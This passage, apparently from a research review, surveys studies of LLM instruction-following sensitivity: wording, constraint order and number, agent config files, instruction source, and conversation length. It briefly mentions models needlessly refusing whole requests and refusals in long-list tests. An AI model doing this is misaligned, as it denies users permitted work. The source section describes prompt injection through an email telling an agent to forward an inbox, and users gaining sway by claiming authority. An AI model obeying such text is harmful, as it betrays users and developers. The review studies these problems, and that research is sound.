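| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | | 36.9% |
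| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | | 18.7% |

The gap in compliance between wordings was 21 points in the first round and 30.5 in the second. Compliance under the two wordings used in both rounds changed by no more than a point.

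Negation is a doubtful explanation for the lower compliance, although language models have long had trouble with it. In the table, "Do not fail to answer" is negative and did as well as the plain wording. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" contains two negative expressions and was only 2.6 points behind, a difference that could be chance.

Zhan and colleagues then tested two wordings with no negative element on nine of the models. The plain instruction got 54.9% compliance, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" got 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" got 36.7%. The last of these, an ordinary affirmative sentence, lowered compliance almost as much as the worst of the original "avoid" wordings, which got 33.8% from the same models. Sentence length and placing the number late in the sentence both seem to matter, but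 the experiment did not vary every feature separately, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

#### Different models have different weak spots

The effects of rewording varied widely between models, whereas a wording that was simply hard to understand should affect most of them similarly. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 4.7%, 4.0% and 5.0% of the time in three separate collections, compared with 49% to 55% with the plain wording. The same "avoid" sentence had little effect on Claude Opus 4.8, which complied 78% to 83% of the time, but "Use no word count except N" reduced its compliance from 80.7% to 24.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with "Never use more or fewer than N words" (67.0%) than with the plain instruction (58.3%).

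These results look much more like Model B than Model A. The difficulty depends on the combination of model and sentence, as we would expect if training had tied some phrasings to compliance more firmly than others.

The reshuffling also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording and fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. In all, 24.1% of the pairs of models changed order. Some swaps happen by chance. Repeating the plain wording in the second round reversed 5 of the 55 pairs, or 9%. The mildest of the five alternative wordings in that round reversed 7.4%, no more than repetition did, but the harsher ones clearly reversed more.

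#### Do people read the sentences the same way?

Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each wording required exactly N words. For every wording they judged, at least 90% of the answers were yes. The plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both got a unanimous yes, yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second. This gap is the study's strongest evidence, because a misunderstanding that people share cannot explain it.

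The human check was small, with 20 judgments for each wording. It covered the plain instruction and the five alternatives from the second round, but not the direct prohibitions or the double negatives from the first. It also showed only that people understand the sentences. Few users would write "Use no word count except 8", so a representative sample of real requests would probably show a smaller gap. The late-number wording is harder to dismiss because many people might write something like it.

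#### Other constraints

Language models find it difficult to count words exactly, and rewording an instruction may affect compliance more when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. When Zhan and colleagues accepted any length from 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a plain instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" version. The wording gap shrank to 8.8 points, as expected if wording matters less when there is more room for error.

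Difficulty doesn't fully explain the effect of wording. Using a given keyword exactly once is much easier than hitting an exact length, yet rewording the keyword instruction had the largest average effect across the six models. Compliance fell from 77.4% with the plain instruction to 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. GPT-4o mini dropped from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%. In most failures, the model left the keyword out altogether. A model might do that if "avoid" near a word usually meant a ban on that word in training, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

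The effect reversed when the instruction asked for data in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Compliance was 13.1% with the plain instruction and 20.6% with the "avoid" version, so a rule such as "never phrase a demand negatively" would not fit all of these results.

### When the scoring is at fault

Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored, not from the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored the answers first with the usual automatic methods, then by using a language model to check whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

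The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to take the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model writes. A template that encourages a different style of reply can change those probabilities even when the model would have answered correctly in its own words. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

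Rankings also became steadier. On the same benchmark, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The problem was bad scoring rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, stability was almost the same whether the program or the judge scored the answers.

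This is a serious objection to much of the older evidence, but it has far less force against IFEval++ and WISE, because those tests measure whether the model followed the instruction. When a user asks for the capital of France, a scoring program that rejects "It's Paris" because it isn't the letter B has marked a correct answer wrong. But a six-word reply to a request for five words does break the instruction, and a judge should count it as a failure.

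Strict scoring could still mislead if some wordings led models to add harmless text around a compliant answer. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4% of answers under every wording. The errors were often large. Answers missed the target by an average of 0.71 words with the plain instruction and 2.96 words with the worst wording in the first round. Asked for five words on the largest planet, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain instruction, but only "Jupiter" when told to use no word count except five.

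The objection applies more strongly to the JSON test. Claude Haiku 4.5 often produced what looked like a correct JSON object but wrapped it in formatting marks, so the checker rejected the whole answer. Both Claude models in that test scored zero with every wording. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% to 55.0% with the "avoid" version, and in a published example it complied by leaving the marks out. The marks would matter to a program reading the output directly, but a person copying the answer from a chat window might not notice them.

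For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The results complicate their conclusion. On 27% of the questions, the model's answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 12% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48% for the very hard science questions of GPQA Diamond.

Gemma-2's average score on ARC-Challenge had a tiny standard deviation across templates, but the correctness of its answers changed on 14% of the sampled questions. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A researcher comparing models can rely on a stable average, but it doesn't help a user who asks one question in one wording and gets a wrong answer.

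### A robot trained on one phrasing

Chatbots learn from such varied text that it is hard to say which phrasings their training favoured. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied robot controllers whose training phrasings are known. The controllers turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Developers had trained each one on ten simulated tasks, with one fixed sentence per task, and the standard test uses the same sentences.

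The robot controller OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of attempts when given the training sentence and 47.6% when given a paraphrase. To find out how much of the loss was random, Li and colleagues had the controller sample four actions from the same paraphrase at each step and carry out the one closest to the others. Success rose to 58.0%, so reducing the randomness recovered about a quarter of the loss. The rest came from the wording itself. This is the result to expect when a model learns to link each wording to actions separately and has almost nothing else to learn from.

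A model judge had approved all the paraphrases as equivalent, but one of the researchers reviewed 240 of them and judged that 78, or 32%, changed the task. The losses persisted on the remaining pairs. The disagreement is still a reason for caution about any test that uses one language model to write paraphrases and another to approve them. IFEval++ does this, although its screening performed well on planted errors.

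The researchers also deliberately gave the controllers the wrong instruction. Paraphrasing hurt two stronger controllers' performance only in the one group of tasks where their success depended on the instruction. In the other groups, they could largely tell what to do from the scene, so neither the instruction nor its wording made much difference. A controller can therefore perform consistently across paraphrases because it ignores the request, and the same could happen with a chatbot whose default behaviour already satisfies an instruction.

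### Rewording requests to agents

An agent could be more sensitive to wording than a chatbot, because its first misreading can affect every later step. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with repeated runs and with paraphrases. The agents worked on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had dropped another 24 airline tasks because the tasks or their answer keys contained errors.

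They ran each task five times with the same prompt and calculated

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and close to 0 if the results are nearly even. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), this is the variance between repeated runs from the earlier formula, rescaled so that less variance gives a higher score. Five runs are few, and the measure flatters erratic agents: one that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 where its true score is 0.

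For wording, they generated five paraphrases of each task and calculated

prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, capped at 1

An agent that succeeds on 80% of the originals and 72% of the paraphrases scores 0.9. Because the score is capped at 1, an agent gets no credit for doing better on the paraphrases, so random variation can only lower its score. And because the ratio compares averages, an agent that succeeded on 80% of both would score 1 even if it failed on different tasks each time.

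Outcome consistency was low for every model. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation came from sources such as hardware rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For an agent, a single failure on a reworded request is especially poor evidence about wording, because the agent might also have failed on a second try at the original request.

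Rewording the request affected some models much more than others, and the differences between models were larger than for any other disturbance. The newest models generally did somewhat better. Most agents coped when the researchers injected tool errors or changed the format of the data the tools returned, with scores close to 1 on τ-bench. One likely reason some agents handled tool errors better than rewording is that an agent can see a tool error and try again, but gets no signal when it has misread a request.

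The effect of paraphrasing also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little performance on τ-bench when instructions were paraphrased, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow a narrow set of valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm. In open-ended web research, a slightly different reading can lead to different searches, sources and answers.

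The study does not settle how much rewording adds to the ordinary variation between runs. Each agent faced the same tasks both repeatedly and in paraphrase, but the two scores are on different scales, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A direct comparison would count how often an agent succeeded on all five repeats and how often it succeeded on all five paraphrases. The results also come from only one harness per benchmark, and they measure success at whole tasks, which an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to compliance. An early draft of the paper contained an error in calculating the consistency scores, so the final version is the one to quote.

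### Repeats and variants together

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test of consistency, varies the question and also repeats it. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, each time in a fresh conversation. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

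Their strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four variants right on four runs each, 16 answers in total. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

pass^4 = (c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3)

A variant scores 1 for six correct answers but only 1/3 for five. The family's score is the product of its four variants' scores. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models got at least one of the 16 answers right about 80 percentage points more often than it got all 16 right.

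A model that got each answer right independently 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models got all 16 right far more often, so their errors, like GPT-5's, are concentrated in a few families.

This is indirect evidence about the effect of wording. The benchmark tests whether answers are correct, and only 52 of the 544 questions concern following a constraint. The variants keep the logic of a question but may change its details and its answer, so they are more like related prompts than paraphrases. The researchers also chose questions and variants that at least one of their trial models had failed, which makes errors more common than in everyday use. And 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which better compliance would not fix.

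## Do the order, number and source of instructions matter?

Many prompts contain a long list of instructions. A company's system prompt might set a tone, a length limit and a dozen banned phrases, and a programmer's project file can run to hundreds of lines. After wording each instruction, the writer still has to decide how many to include, what order to list them in and where to put them. If models have a stable disposition to comply, order at least should make little difference, because rearranging a list doesn't change what the model has to do.

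### Rearranging the same constraints

In the WISE test, placing a number late in a sentence seemed to lower compliance. Order experiments move whole constraints instead. Suppose a prompt asks for a product review that is under 100 words, contains no commas and mentions the price. These three constraints can be ordered six ways, with each constraint appearing twice in each position. The researcher runs all six orders with the task unchanged, checks every constraint, and calculates compliance for each position. Every position holds the same mix of constraints, so differences in difficulty can't explain a gap between positions. Seven constraints have 5,040 orders, so researchers run only a sample.

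In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lists of constraints in a benchmark called MOSAIC. Its 4,000 prompts attach between 1 and 20 constraints to short business writing tasks, such as a marketing email for a savings account. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more with constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied more with those near the end. The paper plots these effects but doesn't give numbers for their size.

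The early advantage may be partly an artefact of the formula:

compliance at position p = responses that meet the constraint in position p ÷ responses to prompts with at least p constraints

A fair comparison of positions uses lists of the same length, because late positions occur only in long lists, where a model may meet fewer constraints overall. For example, if position has no effect and a model meets 95% of constraints in lists of five and 85% in lists of twenty, then with equal numbers of both lists, the first position scores 90% and the twentieth 85%. This apparent early advantage comes entirely from list length. The late advantage is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

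Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, avoided the problem by giving every list in their main test seven constraints. They combined 200 tasks with ten sets of constraints each and put every set in 12 orders, for 24,000 prompts. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them and gave each order a score:

order score = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) ÷ all pairs

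The score runs from −1, when the constraints are ordered from easiest to hardest, to 1, when they are ordered from hardest to easiest. If A is the hardest of three constraints and C the easiest, the order A, C, B scores 1/3, because the harder constraint comes first in two of the three pairs and second in the other.

Putting the hardest constraints first raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with individual constraints from 53.3% to 61.0%, and the share of its responses that met all seven constraints from 1.95% to 3.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance varied by about 5 points depending on the order. Most of Llama's gain came from a few kinds of constraint. Its compliance with language requirements rose from 28.2% to 67.1%, while compliance with length limits barely changed and compliance with content requirements fell from 81.2% to 74.6%. The effect is large enough to matter, but all six models in the study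 date from 2024 or earlier.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect or find none. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 favoured words early in a list, while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between position and compliance in lists of ten instructions, and those in the middle were generally followed no less often than those at the ends. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) reports the broadest null result for newer models. She shuffled lists of up to 12 constraints for 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, and the correlation between position and compliance averaged only 0.029 in absolute value.

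Position may matter most when a task is difficult for a model but does not overwhelm it. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified keywords. They divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio showed almost no bias for short lists, then peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords, where models missed late keywords more often. With more than 300 keywords, it mostly fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5, as errors spread through the whole list. Difficulty could also explain why order affected Llama 3 8B with just seven constraints, since it failed nearly half of them. But Vasileva's models also performed poorly and showed no similar effect, so difficulty is at best part of the explanation.

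A change in score after reordering does not always mean the new order caused it. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, sorted lists of twenty instructions by category, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 62.7% to 50.1%. Adding padding to the original lists lowered compliance to 48.6%, so the model may have been reacting to any change to the prompt rather than to the new order. Sorting changed the other two models' scores by only a point.

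### Adding more instructions

Suppose a model follows each instruction 98% of the time, and failing one doesn't affect the others. Its chance of following both of two instructions is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. Its chance of following all of fifty is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, although it breaks only one instruction per response on average.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the 98% rate holds as the list grows. If the model instead either followed all fifty instructions or broke all fifty, 98% of its responses would be perfect. If it broke exactly one instruction in every response, no response would be perfect.

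Vasileva's results support independence, at least roughly, but not a constant rate. A program checked every constraint, and another program screened out impossible combinations. Failures on pairs of constraints had an average correlation of 0.067, where 1 would mean that they always occurred together. The strongest links had mundane causes, such as a wrong number of sentences breaking two rules that both depended on it. Meanwhile, average compliance with each constraint fell as constraints were added, closely following this formula:

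compliance per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. At eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying the 41% average by itself eight times would predict less than 0.1%, partly because that average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. Independence therefore has to be tested within a model, using the rate for each constraint.

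Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, also tests the constant rate. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked whether each essay met all its rules. The table shows the success rates we would expect for longer lists, based on the rate with ten rules, if failures were independent and the rate per rule stayed the same.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5, expected | Claude Sonnet 5, actual | Gemini 3.5 Flash, expected | Gemini 3.5 Flash, actual |
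|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 93.8% | | 91.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 75.0% | 84% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 77% | 23.8% | 71% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 60% | 0% | 51% | 1.9% |

When the lists reached forty rules, both models did far worse than expected. Every list included the same five harder rules, on things like length and paragraph count, and the added rules only required or banned particular words. Longer lists therefore had easier rules on average, so the models would have done better than expected if each rule had been as easy to follow in a long list as in a short one.

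*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) also found that older models complied steadily less as the number of compatible instructions on the same writing tasks rose from one to ten. A simple statistical model given only the number of instructions predicted the share of fully compliant answers to within about 10%. With ten instructions, a scoring program passed 21.3% of answers and a GPT-4o judge passed 65.7%, so a study relying on that judge would have missed most of the decline.

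Some reported declines in compliance include failures that no model could avoid, because the instructions contradicted each other. Anand and Chattaraj drew up to twenty instructions at random from a pool of 22, without removing contradictions. Compliance per instruction fell from about 96% with one instruction to 60% with twenty for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But the pool contained 15 pairs that were impossible to follow together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and any given pair would appear in 82% of the twenty-instruction lists. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed the instruction to produce valid JSON, which made it break four others, including one for a heading that JSON cannot contain.

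The study also found that models sometimes failed to combine compatible instructions. They could write exactly five bullet points or include a section on assumptions, but never both in the same answer. The study reports such conflicts in about 12% of the possible pairs, slightly above its own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. These conflicts are evidence that compliance with one instruction is not completely independent of the others, so the choice of instructions to combine can matter as much as their number.

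#### Has the limit moved?

IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asks models to include a list of keywords in a business report, once suggested a limit of a few hundred instructions. Given 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o dropped quickly even on fairly short lists.

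Those figures are out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Results for three of the original models were fairly close to the old ones, but the newer models were so accurate at 500 keywords that Arize had to lengthen the lists. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Some failures at these lengths were refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning before writing the report.

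Yet in Vasileva's test, even the best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. The two results are compatible because the instructions are different. A model can include a keyword anywhere in a report, whereas a sentence count or a limit on word length depends on everything it writes. Vasileva's models wrote the exact number of paragraphs requested every time when that was the only constraint, but only 40% of the time across all list lengths. They included required words 98% and 80% of the time, respectively. The IFScale rerun is strong evidence of progress with long checklists, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many varied rules a system prompt can safely hold.

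Even for one simple kind of rule, the number a model can follow depends on how often the rules apply. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of word replacements to make in meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy under the reference conditions, but only 18 or 19 when the text required replacements throughout.

Vasileva also tried to recover the lost compliance. Asking models to plan first didn't help, but raising the output limit did, so some low scores may come from answers that reached the limit. Giving three models five attempts raised their rate of fully compliant answers by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. Many failures therefore recurred on the same prompts, as they do for Model B, which always fails on its fifth wording.

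### Instructions in a coding agent's files

Coding agents often take standing instructions from a file in the project folder, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the layout of these files affects compliance. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the agents wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence was good evidence that the instruction had an effect. The instruction was also so simple that misunderstanding could explain few failures.

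The study covered 1,650 sessions with the agent Claude Code, mostly running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied four features of the files. The table gives the share of functions with the correct comment.

| Feature | Settings | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
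| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory instruction in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features, nor any of the three combinations McMillan tested, had a statistically detectable effect. The evidence for no effect was strongest for file length and contradiction, where a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1. For position and number of files, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 6 points. It did not test files of several thousand lines, and its contradictory instruction banned comments inside functions without mentioning `// @tracked`.

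The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when agents built a new analytics page and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each further function. From a starting point of 64%, compliance would fall to about 63% after one more function and 50% after ten. The trend varied widely between tasks, with no overall decline in one and a steep decline in another. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs replication.

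In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agents still complied 55% of the time afterwards, so they had not simply lost the instruction. Their compliance was unreliable even though the layout of the files had little effect on it, which shows that a disposition can be stable under rearrangement without being strong.

### Who gave the instruction?

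The same sentence can come from a developer, a user or a web page that an agent has opened. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank these sources, with system text above user text and user text above tool output. The ranking is meant to settle conflicts. If a system prompt limits the model to cooking and a user asks for tax advice, the model should follow the system prompt, but it should still follow user requests that don't conflict with it, such as a choice of recipe. Tool output ranks last because anyone might have written it. If an agent reads an email that says "forward this inbox to me", it should treat the sentence as information about the email, not as an order.

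Putting instructions in the system prompt rather than the user's message doesn't guarantee better compliance. Eliav moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance per rule rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for one Qwen model, but fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The test doesn't show which source a model follows when the two conflict.

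*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) found that models did not reliably prioritize system instructions over user instructions when the two conflicted. Claims of authority or expertise and other social cues influenced them more than the formal markers that separate system text from user text. One plausible reason is that people defer to bosses and experts throughout the text that models learn from, whereas the formal markers appear mainly in later training. If so, a user who claims to be the company's chief executive could gain influence that the developer never granted.

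Later results confirm that models still don't reliably prioritize instructions by source, but they change the explanation. The Qwen model that Kariyappa and Suh tested often ranked the sources wrongly. In the study of competing tasks, however, the most common failure came after a model had worked out the right priority, so knowing the ranking is evidently not enough. Neither result shows whether claimed authority still influences current models as much.

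McMillan's finding that a contradictory instruction had no effect doesn't settle the question either. Both instructions came from project files of similar standing, so the model had no clear ranking to apply and may have followed the more specific instruction for that reason.

### Is giving way a failure to comply?

A model that follows a higher-ranking instruction over a lower-ranking one is still showing a disposition to comply, because compliance depends on the whole set of instructions and their sources. A model that obeyed every sentence in its context would score higher on a simple count of instructions followed, but it would also obey an instruction in an email to hand over the contents of the user's inbox.

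A model that follows the instruction from a higher source may not be deferring to that source, because models follow some instructions more often than others regardless of source. Vasileva included pairs of constraints that could not both be satisfied, such as a ban on digits and a demand for numbers with a particular sum. The models kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the demand for the sum. If the ban had been in the system prompt and the demand in the user's message, a researcher might have mistaken this result for deference to the system prompt.

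Swapping the sources of two conflicting instructions can show whether a model follows the ranking of sources or answers from habit. Suppose the system prompt asks for French and the user asks for English, and a researcher then swaps the requests. A model that follows the ranking answers in French the first time and English the second, while a model that answers in English both times matches the system prompt only after the swap, and only by habit. The same design can test social cues if the researcher adds a claim of seniority to the lower-ranking instruction and measures how often the answer changes. Such changes count against a disposition to comply, unless the developer has told the model to accept such claims.

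Scoring should also allow for partial conflicts. If a user asks for a document summary that includes the document's access code, and the system prompt forbids revealing the code, the compliant answer is a summary without it. Refusing the whole request would obey the system prompt but needlessly fail the user, and a checker that looked only for the code would miss that failure.

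## Does compliance fall as a conversation grows longer?

Several things change at once as a conversation grows longer. Suppose a user planning a holiday starts by asking for replies of under a hundred words. Thirty turns later, the model's context holds thousands more tokens. The user may also have added rules, such as prices in euros and no museums, and given the details of the trip one at a time: the dates, then the budget, then a child's nut allergy. If the replies now exceed a hundred words, the cause could be the number of turns, the number of tokens, the number of constraints or the fact that the information came in pieces.

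Eliav found that adding constraints lowers compliance even in single prompts, so researchers have to keep the number of constraints fixed before they can attribute a decline to conversation length.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either all at once or over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One original problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the building rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

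A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The test software scored every answer the tested model attempted, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The split version therefore allowed several attempts, while the original allowed only one.

As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores were 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so splitting the instructions had not lost much information or made the wording much harder.

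Spreading the same pieces over a conversation lowered scores far more. Fifteen models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction. Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%, but their task-by-task results show a larger average loss, 39% of the single-message score. When writing commands for other software, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3%.

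To find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks, the researchers compared good and bad runs of the same instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. On a task marked right or wrong, a wide gap means the same instruction succeeded in some conversations and failed in others. Most of these failures therefore vary from run to run, like Model A's, rather than recurring every time, like Model B's.

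Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, shrank GPT-4o's gap on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but its gap on split instructions was still about 30. Outputs still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Adding turns beyond the second made no major difference. The researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and both models were already unreliable with two pieces. The main problem seems to be that models guess the missing details, commit to an answer too early and then build on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples from similar mathematics conversations in which a detail the model invented in one turn led to a wrong final answer.

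These tests measure correct solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance. *SWE-IF* (2025) measured instruction following in coding and found the opposite effect on one of its benchmarks, where models scored 3% to 4.5% higher when they received the instructions over several turns instead of all at once. The models were revising code they had already written, so each new instruction gave them a specific change to make. Holding back information that the model needs from the start seems to do much more harm than adding a request later.

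Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is split across a conversation. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team reran its experiment, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss on questions both with and without a document search, although splitting a question also changed which documents the search found. Further training can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

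### Fifty turns under the same rules

In Laban's test, the user's request was incomplete until the last piece arrived. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, instead gave models complete rules and checked whether they kept following them for 50 turns. The researchers took the rules, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", from real conversations with chatbots. They removed rules that models usually satisfied without being asked, so a pass is unlikely to be a coincidence.

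The researchers simulated 1,400 conversations in which a person with a particular job and interests asks about daily life. The test settings used the same questions and differed only in their constraints. A response counted as correct if it satisfied every constraint in force at that turn.

| How constraints arrive | Average fall by turn 50, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
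| One at the start | 26% | 11% to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall, so the smaller falls in the last column are not typical. The 63% figure also exaggerates the effect of length, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. A fairer comparison starts at turn 11, when a model given a new constraint every five turns received its third. From then on, it had as many constraints as a model given three at the start but was less accurate, so the way constraints accumulate matters as well as their number.

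Replacing the constraint every five or ten turns returned average accuracy to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. A long context evidently doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. The decline depends more on what has happened since the instruction was given. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

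When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers kept only the most recent part, which may have cut off rules from the first turn. This can't explain the 27% fall in the random setting, where every active constraint had arrived within the previous 15 turns.

The model judge is also unlikely to have caused the decline. In a trial on responses with known labels, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant responses and accepted 0.7% of violations. The true scores are probably somewhat higher, but the judge would have had to become stricter over the conversation to create a decline.

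### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

In SEQUOR, turns and tokens increase together. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate them in 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. The study also compared rules that require something with rules that forbid something.

In each trial, the model helps a software team investigate a failed connection, using simulated tools to read logs and run commands. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge the file's eight formatting rules. The user then requests a few specific checks and, in the longer trials, keeps asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checks the summary against the eight rules. Most combinations of model, conversation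 length and experimental condition had 30 trials.

The three conditions, or arms, differed in how much text the harness added:

- One arm had only the conversation and three basic tools.
- Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
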